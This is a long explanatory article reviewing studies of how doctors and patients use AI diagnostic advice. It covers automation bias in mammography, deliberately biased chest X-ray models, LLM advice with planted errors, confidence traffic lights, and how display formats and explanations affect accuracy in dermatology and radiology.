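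Some evidence suggests that a tool made for assessing symptoms can improve how people seek care. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that tracked patients' intentions and the care they received after using such a tool. Patients became less uncertain and used healthcare more appropriately. This result doesn't contradict the Oxford trial, because a guided assessment is a different product from a general chatbot.

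Another approach is to send the conversation to a doctor, so that the patient doesn't have to remember or interpret the chatbot's suggestions. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tried this with 100 patients at a primary care practice in Boston. Up to five days before an appointment, each patient had a text conversation with AMIE, a Google system that takes a medical history. AMIE summarised the history and invited the patient to correct it before suggesting any diagnoses. The doctor received a transcript and a summary.

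AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first three suggestions included it in 75%. But the final diagnosis came from the patient's records eight weeks later, and the doctors who treated the patients had been sent AMIE's list, which may have influenced some of their diagnoses. Independent clinicians who did not know which lists were AMIE's rated them and the doctors' lists about equally good, but judged the doctors' plans for treatment and tests more practical and cost-effective.

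The conditions were also much safer than those at home. Clinic staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care, so a case like the sudden headache should never have reached AMIE. A physician watched every conversation and corrected any errors with the patient afterwards. No conversation met the criteria for being stopped, but physicians corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which covers a later report on 98 patients. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients fared better than they would have with an ordinary appointment.

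<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: this section does not use S11 or S12, the two copies of Bean and colleagues' journal article. The research tool refused the preprint and said not to seek it elsewhere, which may cover these copies too. The trial is told from the press release, news coverage and a co-author's article, so results by model, transcript counts and the detailed simulated-patient results are missing. They can be added if the journal article is cleared for use. -->

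## Doctors given wrong advice, and attempts to calibrate their trust

When a doctor and an AI give the same wrong answer, the doctor may have followed the AI or made the same mistake independently, as physicians in the Madrid trial often did when they could not see the AI's suggestions. An AI that is right 95% of the time makes only 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, and many of these will be on hard cases that doctors also get wrong. Researchers can better tell which happened if they write wrong advice themselves, because they can then produce as many errors as they need, on cases of any difficulty. In the cleanest design, some doctors see right advice and others see wrong advice on the same case, so the advice is the only systematic difference between the two groups.

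These experiments matter because hospitals count on doctors to catch an AI's mistakes. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that people don't always review an AI's output effectively and consistently. One reason may be automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

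Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from a simulated system that the radiologists believed was a new AI system. For each mammogram, it suggested a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

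| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall, if 70% of suggestions are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column combines the other two in the proportions of the final 40 mammograms, where 28 suggestions were right. The inexperienced radiologists did about as well as people who accept 80% of all suggestions without being able to tell which are wrong. They may have been slightly better at spotting wrong suggestions than this comparison implies, since a radiologist can reject a wrong category and then choose another wrong one. They would still have got more mammograms right by accepting every suggestion.

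The very experienced radiologists were about as accurate as the simulated AI. If they had used a better AI in the same way, they would have been less accurate than it was. For example, with suggestions that were right 90% of the time, they would have been right on 79% of mammograms.

The drop from 80% to 20% overstates the harm done by a wrong suggestion because it compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged this limitation. If, for example, inexperienced radiologists would have chosen the correct category 60% of the time unaided, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. If they would have been correct 40% of the time, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 40 points and wrong ones lowered it by 20.

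The experiment also does not show how often errors would occur in everyday practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use produce, and that no patient depended on the readings. If an AI gave wrong suggestions in 3% of cases and accuracy fell by 40 points in those cases, radiologists would make about 12 extra errors per 1,000 mammograms. The drop might differ in practice, because radiologists who rarely see the AI fail might check it less carefully than those in the experiment did.

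In a 2026 eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without an AI's prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and deliberately included an unusually large number of AI errors.

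The readers' eyes also rested on these cases less often and for less time. With the older software, Alberdi and colleagues could not tell whether readers search an unmarked image less thoroughly or notice the cancer and dismiss it. Less looking fits the first explanation better, though a reader who quickly dismisses a feature also spends less time looking at it.

### A biased model and its heat maps

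Some AI errors follow a pattern because the AI has learned a misleading shortcut from its training data. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians could recognise such errors. They built deliberately biased models, including one that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older.

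The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in the United States. Each vignette described a patient with acute respiratory failure and included a chest X-ray, and participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. They judged two vignettes without an AI, then three with an ordinary model's predictions and three with a biased model's. About half of the participants also saw a heat map, which highlights the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the prediction.

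The clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgments without the AI. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

This experiment had a baseline without AI, so its 11.3-point drop measures harm more directly than the drop in the mammography experiment does. The Hospitalist reports that most of the loss was in specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. One would expect this error from clinicians who believed the model, because it found pneumonia in nearly everyone over 80.

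The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy about four times as much as the ordinary model raised it. If these effects stayed the same in other mixtures of cases, an AI without heat maps would make clinicians less accurate overall once more than about 20% of its predictions were biased.

The heat maps reduced the loss by only 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made no difference. Even a benefit at the top of that range would have left the clinicians about four points worse off than without the AI. The maps highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, such as bones that looked less dense because the patient was old. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians to see that the model was behaving incorrectly and stop relying on it.

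A heat map protects only clinicians who know how to interpret it. In Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour explains that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model. A clinician who thinks the highlighted area shows where to look for disease may study it closely without asking why the model highlighted it.

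### Physicians trained to question a chatbot

Training might help clinicians who don't know how to check an AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Ihsan Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran the trial in the summer of 2025.

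The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use their ordinary references and, if they wished, read recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate, clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points, with an interval from 8.3 to 19.7. Physicians given the flawed advice also chose the correct leading diagnosis less often, 76.1% of the time compared with 90.5%. Only half the vignettes contained errors, so if the flawed advice didn't lower scores on the other half, it lowered them by an average of about 28 points on the vignettes with errors.

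Qazi's team concludes that even physicians with AI training are susceptible to automation bias. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the course helped. Physicians without the training might have lost more than 14 points.

### Whether the machine matters

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that the trial shows the ordinary effect of false information rather than a bias specific to machines. A physician who receives a wrong laboratory result will also make worse diagnoses, and nobody would attribute that to a bias towards laboratories. People who do worse when a machine misinforms them show automation bias only if they give its claim more weight than they would give the same claim from another source, or more than the evidence in front of them justifies.

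Both groups in the trial received advice from the same chatbot, so the results fit either view. Researchers could test the two views by adding a control group, given the same flawed text but told it came from an experienced colleague. If these physicians made as many mistakes as those who thought the text came from ChatGPT, the ChatGPT label would not be the cause, but if they caught more of the errors, the label would be making people less critical.

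Measuring how much the wrong advice misled physicians would require another group working without advice, because the physicians with flawed advice also lost the help that the others received. Suppose that physicians scored 85% on the three altered vignettes with right advice, 57% with wrong advice, and 70% with none. Of the 28 points between right and wrong advice, 15 would come from losing the help and 13 from being misled.

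Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already compared the two sources in an experiment with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each person saw eight chest X-ray cases with written advice, which was wrong for two cases chosen at random. All the advice came from human experts, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

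Compared with right advice, wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points among radiologists and 38 among the other physicians. The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference in either group. This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up that used only correct advice, reports that physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI. They also rated AI advice more highly than participants in the first experiment had, possibly because the earlier participants had seen the supposed AI make mistakes. People tend to forgive mistakes less readily in a machine than in a person.

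Neither X-ray experiment tested a chatbot, whose fluent, confident prose might be more persuasive than a short written finding, so it would still be worth running a control group that is told the same text came from a colleague. So far, the evidence that wrong advice misleads doctors is much stronger than the evidence that it misleads them more because it comes from a machine.

Even if doctors treat AI and human advice alike, they may be misled more often once an AI is installed. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague for an opinion. Software can give advice on every patient before the doctor has formed a view. The researchers suggest that showing advice only on request might reduce over-reliance. The later chatbot trial gives some reason to doubt this, since its physicians were free to ignore the recommendations and the errors still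 lowered their scores.

### Gullible doctors or difficult cases

Gaube and colleagues found that 28% of radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis every time they received wrong advice, while another 28% never did. They conclude that some physicians are consistently susceptible to wrong advice and others are consistently critical of it. A hospital might hope to identify the susceptible doctors and train them separately.

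But each radiologist saw only two cases with wrong advice. The two figures imply that radiologists were right on about half of these cases. If every radiologist had a 50% chance of being right on each case, about 25% would get both wrong and 25% would get both right. The observed shares are only slightly higher, so they are weak evidence that some radiologists are much more susceptible to wrong advice than others. None of the characteristics the researchers measured, such as years of experience, predicted who was susceptible.

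The case itself seems to have mattered more. Wrong advice was especially harmful when the abnormality was somewhere doctors often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of a lung. A doctor who doesn't look there has no evidence against the advice. The physicians were also less confident in diagnoses that turned out to be wrong, so they had some sense of which cases needed another look, even if they didn't act on it.

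### Why less trust is the wrong remedy

Warning doctors to trust AI less might lower their opinion of its advice without changing how often they follow it. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but followed it just as often.

A warning that did change their behaviour could easily make them less accurate. Take a doctor who, like the person in the example from Schoeffer and colleagues, cannot tell good advice from bad. If the AI is right in a share *a* of yes-or-no cases and the doctor accepts a share *q* of its advice, the doctor's accuracy is

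*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

Lowering *q* lowers the total for any AI that is right more than half the time. The table shows the result for 1,000 cases, of which the AI gets 900 right.

| Share of advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 820 |
| 80% | 80 | 180 | 740 |
| 70% | 70 | 270 | 660 |

Each step down the table prevents ten cases of over-reliance but causes 90 of under-reliance. Most of this increase in errors would not show up in a trial where half the advice is wrong, because rejecting more advice would then prevent as many errors as it caused.

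Real doctors can tell good advice from bad to some extent, and a warning might make them check each case more carefully instead of rejecting more advice at random. That would help, but they would have to do it for all 1,000 cases to find the 100 errors.

Doctors under-rely on AI often enough to make the trade-off a practical problem. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment gave the AI's predictions about a quarter of the weight they should have. In a study of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer, examiners disregarded correct indications from an AI in nearly 16% of all cases, according to *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*. The paper suggests that examiners, especially experienced ones, did this partly because the advice came from an algorithm, a tendency called algorithm aversion.

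In 9% of the decisions they changed, the examiners abandoned a correct answer that the AI supported and chose a wrong one. Simple stubbornness does not explain these changes. Aversion to the AI might, but so might ordinary second thoughts about a difficult image.

Doctors have to calibrate their trust in an AI case by case. A doctor who correctly believes that an AI is right 90% of the time has the right average level of trust, but still doesn't know which 10% of its advice to reject. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that the measures used in research on these tools, such as trust, reliance and acceptance, often fail to capture when an AI is useful to clinicians.

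### A traffic light for each case

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a case-by-case remedy in a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, both groups received recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors for three of the six vignettes.

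The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was the same for every vignette. The second was a numerical rating of each recommendation, with a red, orange or green light.

The rating was the average confidence of three language models in the recommendation. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, according to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only if all three models gave a confidence of 100%. Everyone saw the same prewritten recommendations, so differences in prompting could not affect the result.

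The physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be quite small or nearly twice the estimate. If the whole gain came from the three vignettes with errors, it was about 15 points on each. The study is a preprint from June 2026.

The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the light, because the same physicians saw both cues. But there is good reason to expect the light to help more than ChatGPT's general accuracy, which is the same whether the current advice is right or wrong and so, by itself, can only make physicians more or less willing to accept advice in general. If the light is red more often when the advice is wrong, physicians can use it to decide which advice to check more carefully.

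In a hypothetical example that leaves out the orange light for simplicity, an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor working alone is right 70% of the time. The doctor accepts the AI's advice when the light is green and ignores it when the light is red. The light is red for 80 of the AI's 100 errors and for 90 of its 900 right answers. The AI is right in 810 of the 830 green cases. In the 170 red cases, the AI is right 90 times and the doctor 119 times. The doctor using the light is therefore right in 929 cases, compared with 900 for the AI alone.

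| Red lights on the AI's 100 errors | Red lights on its 900 right answers | AI right in red cases | Doctor right in red cases | Total right for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90 | 90 of 170 | 119 of 170 | 929 |
| 40 | 90 | 90 of 130 | 91 of 130 | 901 |
| 17 (no better than chance) | 153 | 153 of 170 | 119 of 170 | 866 |

The pair beats the AI only if the doctor is more accurate than the AI in the red cases. The pair barely beats the AI when the light finds 40 of the errors, and does worse than the AI alone when the light comes on at random. Cases that are hard for an AI may also be hard for doctors. If the doctor were right in only half of the 170 red cases in the first row, the pair would score 895.

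### When the light is wrong

A red light on correct advice leads the doctor to doubt it. Even in the best row of the table, 90 of the 170 red lights are false alarms, and a doctor who ignores the AI in those cases will get some of them wrong. Treating a red light as a reason to check the advice, rather than reject it, should reduce these errors.

A wrong green light is more dangerous because it removes the reason to check. The doctor in the example accepts 20 wrong answers under a green light, and might have questioned some of them without it. In the Lahore system, green also means that three models agree with the recommendation, and a physician could easily mistake this agreement for three independent opinions. That would be correlation neglect again, because language models learn from much of the same text and can make the same mistakes.

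The light probably looked more reliable than it would be in a clinic, because the researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice and the rating models had a fair chance of detecting them. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, other models may make the same mistake. One of the three raters was also the model that gave the advice, and a model that has misdiagnosed a patient may well rate the same diagnosis as correct. If shared mistakes halved the number of errors that the light caught, the pair in the example would drop from the first row of the table to the second and lose almost all of its advantage over the AI.

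The strict rule for green gives some protection, since low confidence from a single model turns the light orange. But if the light is orange for nearly every patient, it becomes another general warning. The thresholds also depend on the models' confidence scores for ChatGPT's advice, so routinely overconfident models would rarely produce a red light.

The trial compared physicians who saw the light with physicians who didn't, so it tested whether the light improves on plain advice. It didn't test whether a physician with the AI is more accurate than the AI alone. If three models can detect that a recommendation is wrong, software could also use that signal to correct the recommendation before a physician sees it. A fair test would compare the accuracy of that corrected advice with the accuracy of physicians using the light. It would use mistakes the models actually made, and would show some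 physicians wrong advice with a green light and others the same advice with no light.

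## Skin diagnosis and the way the advice is shown

The traffic light in the Lahore trial changed how physicians saw ChatGPT's advice without changing the advice itself. Skin diagnosis is a good place to study this kind of change because a program that classifies photographs can present the same prediction as a probability for every possible diagnosis, a single suggestion, a set of similar past images or a written explanation. If doctors do better with one form than another, the difference comes from the display, not the program's accuracy.

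### One prediction, several displays

Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, trained an image classifier to sort pigmented skin spots into seven diagnoses, three of them malignant. They recruited 302 readers from 41 countries, just over half of them dermatologists. The readers saw magnified photographs in batches of 28, with four for each diagnosis. They diagnosed each image unaided, then again after seeing one kind of support.

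| Support | Average time for the answer | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI's probability for each of the seven diagnoses | 4.6 seconds | rose from 63.6% to 77.0% |
| AI's probability that the spot was malignant | 5.2 seconds | no improvement |
| Similar past images with known diagnoses, chosen by the AI | 16.5 seconds | no improvement |
| Share of earlier human readers who chose each diagnosis | 4.5 seconds | improved |

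The malignancy score didn't suit the task, because a reader who learns that a spot has an 84% chance of being malignant still has to choose among three malignant diagnoses. Tschandl and colleagues think a single score might work better for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy.

Readers took more than three times as long with the similar images as with the probabilities. The display showed the four closest matches from each of the seven categories, and readers had to compare them by eye, though the network could have summarized the comparison in seven numbers. They enlarged few of the images, and fewer as the test went on. Another way of showing similar images might have worked better.

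Readers who saw the AI's probabilities were about as accurate as the AI, but not more accurate. Because every diagnosis appeared equally often, the fair comparison is with the network's average success rate of 77.7% across the seven diagnoses. In their abstract, Tschandl and colleagues write that good AI support is more accurate than either the AI or physicians alone, but this was not true of individual readers. Accuracy reached 81.0% only when the researchers combined the AI's probabilities with the pooled answers of many readers, more than most clinics could gather for every mole. On the same images, the AI alone scored 76.9%, and pooled readers without AI scored 73.7%.

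The network is now mostly of historical interest, and even in 2020 its score depended heavily on the images. It named the right diagnosis 53.9% of the time on photographs patients took themselves. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) describes a test of a newer model, PanDerm, on a realistic range of skin conditions. PanDerm, working from images alone, did about as well as mid-career doctors and better than novices, but experts with more than ten years' experience did best.

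### What the probabilities told the reader

The probabilities showed readers which diagnosis the AI ranked first and how much more likely it rated that diagnosis than theirs. Readers switched more often when this gap was large. When they kept a diagnosis that the AI had not ranked first, it was usually one that the AI had ranked second or third.

This display takes almost no time to use, but it can lead doctors to reject some good advice. Suppose the AI gives 45% to the right diagnosis and 40% to the doctor's wrong one. The doctor will probably see a near tie and keep the wrong answer. Keeping a first answer is reasonable when the percentages are this close, but it will sometimes be a mistake.

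The least experienced readers changed their first answer in 26.0% of cases and experts in 14.7%. Less experienced readers also gained more from the AI, though the relationship was weak. Confidence, which the researchers inferred from how quickly each person answered, seems to have mattered too. Experts who had hesitated gained 13.4 percentage points from the AI, while those who had answered quickly gained nothing (−0.7 points, with an interval from −6.8 to 5.4) because they were usually right already.

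Tschandl and colleagues suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI or not use it at all. This would save time, but the evidence comes from only 15 experts. The rule also gives no protection when an expert is confident and wrong, which is when a second opinion would be most valuable.

The researchers then tested a faulty AI on 155 readers. They swapped the probabilities so that a random wrong diagnosis received the highest figure, which the network had given to the right one. The median change went from a gain of 9.5 points with the normal AI to a loss of 6.3 points with the faulty one, and the fault affected readers at every level of experience. A network's real mistakes might have lower probabilities, which would give readers some warning, but they would probably also look more plausible than a diagnosis picked at random.

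### A single suggestion, and which button comes first

*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler display on a harder task. The participants included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors from 39 countries. Each saw photographs of inflamed skin and typed up to three possible diagnoses, without knowing which diseases might appear. The AI then suggested one disease, without a probability or an explanation. The doctor could make it the leading diagnosis, add it to the list or ignore it.

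Half of the participants received suggestions from a real classifier that was right 47% of the time. The others received suggestions from the same classifier after the researchers corrected 65% of its errors, which raised its accuracy to 84%. The table shows results with the weaker AI for the eight diseases that made up most of the test.

| | Dermatologists, unassisted | Dermatologists, assisted | Primary care doctors, unassisted | Primary care doctors, assisted |
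|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading diagnosis right | 27% | 36% | 13% | 22% |
| Right diagnosis anywhere on the list | 37% | 60% | 17% | 47% |

Both groups gained nine points in accuracy on the leading diagnosis, a larger proportional improvement for the primary care doctors. With the stronger AI, the primary care doctors' leading diagnoses were four points more accurate than those of unassisted dermatologists.

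A doctor who always listed the weaker AI's suggestion as the top diagnosis would have been right more than half the time on these eight diseases. But the AI had only nine categories to choose from, while the doctors could name any skin disease. Groh and colleagues therefore do not compare the AI with the doctors, and the experiment is better evidence that AI helps doctors than that doctors using AI are less accurate than the AI alone.

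The researchers also varied the order of the three buttons, putting the option to make the suggestion the leading diagnosis at the top for some doctors and at the bottom for others. When it was at the bottom, doctors chose it 9 percentage points less often and instead added the suggestion to their list 9 points more often. The share who ignored the suggestion did not change significantly. As a result, the leading diagnosis was right 12 points less often among dermatologists and 7 points less often among primary care doctors. Moving the button to the bottom lowered dermatologists' accuracy at least as much as giving them the weaker AI.

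Wrong suggestions lowered the accuracy of the leading diagnosis by 1.2 points in both groups, a drop that could be due to chance. Doctors replaced a right leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of the cases with wrong suggestions, but this figure may understate the harm because doctors who are seldom right have few right answers to lose. If primary care doctors were right on 13% of these images, as they were overall, a figure just under 2% would mean they gave up about one in seven of their right answers.

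The doctors also adjusted to the AI's accuracy. The researchers did not disclose it, but showed the correct diagnosis after every image. On images where both versions made the same suggestion, dermatologists changed their list 47% of the time with the stronger AI and 40% with the weaker one. Primary care doctors did so 61% and 54% of the time. These adjustments are small given the large difference in accuracy, and doctors in a clinic rarely get such quick feedback.

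### An even-handed AI and a wider gap

Doctors working without AI were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. For primary care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients, the gap was seven points. The same disease can look different on light and dark skin. Lyme disease, for example, often causes a red or pink ring on light skin, but the ring can be brown, black or purple on dark skin.

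Although the weaker AI was about equally accurate on dark skin (58%) and light skin (56%) for the eight main diseases, primary care doctors who used it improved more on light skin than on dark. This widened the accuracy gap between the two by about five points. Among dermatologists, the gap did not widen significantly.

Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know too little about which diagnoses they can rule out on dark skin. The AI's suggestion helps only if the doctor can judge whether it fits the photograph. A doctor who has rarely seen Lyme disease on dark skin may reject the AI's correct suggestion because the colour looks wrong.

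A later experiment with lay people indirectly supports this explanation. They had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles. An AI designed to be fair across skin tones cut their gap between skin tones from 3.3 points to 1.7. Lay people know too little to question the AI's answer on either skin tone, so they may have followed it about equally on both.

### Explanations that persuade the public but not doctors

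The lay experiment was half of a study by Xu, Hu and colleagues, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis*, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. The figures here come from an earlier version, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025). The 623 lay participants each judged 12 photographs, which the researchers chose so that the AI was right on exactly ten. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can analyse images.

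The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Added to the prediction | When the AI was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation had the largest effect because it made people follow the AI more, whether the AI was right or wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. It still raised accuracy overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same with other AIs, written explanations would lower accuracy overall once the AI's own accuracy fell below about 58%.

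Across all the displays, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. They would have scored 83.3% by accepting every prediction, so they too improved with the AI's help but remained less accurate than the AI alone.

The language model wrote its explanations to support the prediction the classifier had already made, so a wrong prediction came with reasons that sounded as good as those for a right one. In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the language model explained that one half of the mole did not match the other. Asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma, and this mole was somewhat asymmetrical. A lay reader could check the explanation against the photograph, find it roughly true and still reach the wrong conclusion, because they didn't know how asymmetrical a harmless mole can be. Lay people also found vague or generic explanations more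 convincing, according to *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's account of the study for MIT.

In the other half of the study, 153 primary care doctors typed up to three diagnoses per photograph, in a task like the one Groh and colleagues used. The doctors gained most from the prediction alone and least from the written explanation, and wrong advice did not reduce their performance as it did lay people's. Orson Xu, the lead author, told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's reasons against their training. A lay person uses those reasons to form an opinion, and so has nothing to check them against.

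That explanation is plausible, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups also did different tasks. Without the AI, the doctors' leading diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 points. Lay people started at 69.7% on a yes-or-no question, so their accuracy could fall much further.

The doctors resisted much of the AI's correct advice as well as its bad advice. The AI was right on about 79% of their images. With its help, their leading diagnosis was right about 33% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right about 60% of the time. They often listed a correct suggestion without ranking it first, and sometimes they left it out.

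The people who deferred most to the AI were those who did worst without it. Deferring can improve their accuracy on average, since someone who is right 60% of the time gains by following an AI that is right 83% of the time. But they are also the least able to notice when the AI is wrong, which leaves them the most exposed to its errors. The AI did better than people when signs of disease were subtle, but people did much better when the symptoms were atypical or the photograph contained something irrelevant. In those cases, a user who defers gives up a useful opinion of their own.

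Explanations can persuade doctors too. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI* (2023), a study of trust and confidence, 116 clinicians diagnosed melanomas and moles unaided, then with an AI's diagnoses, and then with its reasons as well. In a later eye-tracking paper, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that AI makes dermatologists more accurate and that explanations further raise their confidence and trust. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more often with the diagnoses they saw, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

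Explanations may be more useful as teaching material than when shown with each case. Tschandl and colleagues noticed from heat maps that their network used the surrounding skin to identify actinic keratosis, a growth caused by sun damage. They then taught medical students to look for sun damage around the spot. Working without AI, the students improved their success with this diagnosis from 32.5% to 47.3%.

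### A line of reasoning or a list of possibilities

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways a language model can justify its diagnosis. The team, led from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and LMU Munich, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans and a short history. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

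| Format | GPT-4's own first answer right | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% interval) | Radiologists matched GPT-4's answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists.

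Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors, but their results only partly support this. GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step, so radiologists who saw that reasoning received correct advice on 16 of the 20 cases, compared with 13 for those who saw the list. Their advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference. It disappeared among cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, though that comparison leaves out many of the cases where the format might have mattered.

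Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also no better at rejecting wrong answers than those who saw a plain answer. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they gave the same diagnosis 91% of the time if the reasoning was sound and 94% if it was flawed. If they had been using the reasoning to check the answer, they should have agreed less often when it was flawed. It seems more likely that the reasoning helped partly by improving GPT-4's answers and partly by making radiologists more willing to accept right ones.

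The list of five did worst, although showing seven probabilities had worked well in skin diagnosis. Those seven covered every diagnosis the reader could choose, so the right one was always on the screen, whereas GPT-4's list left it out in a fifth of cases. One patient, a 59-year-old woman with a tumour behind a long-blind eye and signs of cancer elsewhere in her body, had a melanoma of the eye that had spread. The list offered five other diseases, while the step-by-step answer identified the melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so physicians stop thinking of others.

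Reasons also take time to read. The step-by-step answers averaged 189 words and the plain ones 63. At 240 words a minute, the difference adds about half a minute per case, which a radiologist with a long list of scans might not have. A doctor who skims the reasoning may only come away more confident that the answer is right.

### Answering before the advice appears

Another option is to withhold the AI's advice until the doctor has given an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) reports that "cognitive forcing functions", designs that make people think before accepting advice, can reduce over-reliance on AI. Answering first makes the doctor examine the evidence before the AI can direct their attention. It also makes any disagreement obvious, because the doctor has to change a recorded answer to agree with the AI.

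Xu and colleagues tested the effect of order by showing half of their participants the AI's output before they had given their own answer. When the AI was wrong, both lay people and doctors did worse if they had seen its advice first. So the doctors resisted bad advice partly because they had already formed an opinion. Zewe reports that an early explanation made users more deferential, and that it might be better to ask users for a hypothesis first and then have the AI point out other conditions to consider.

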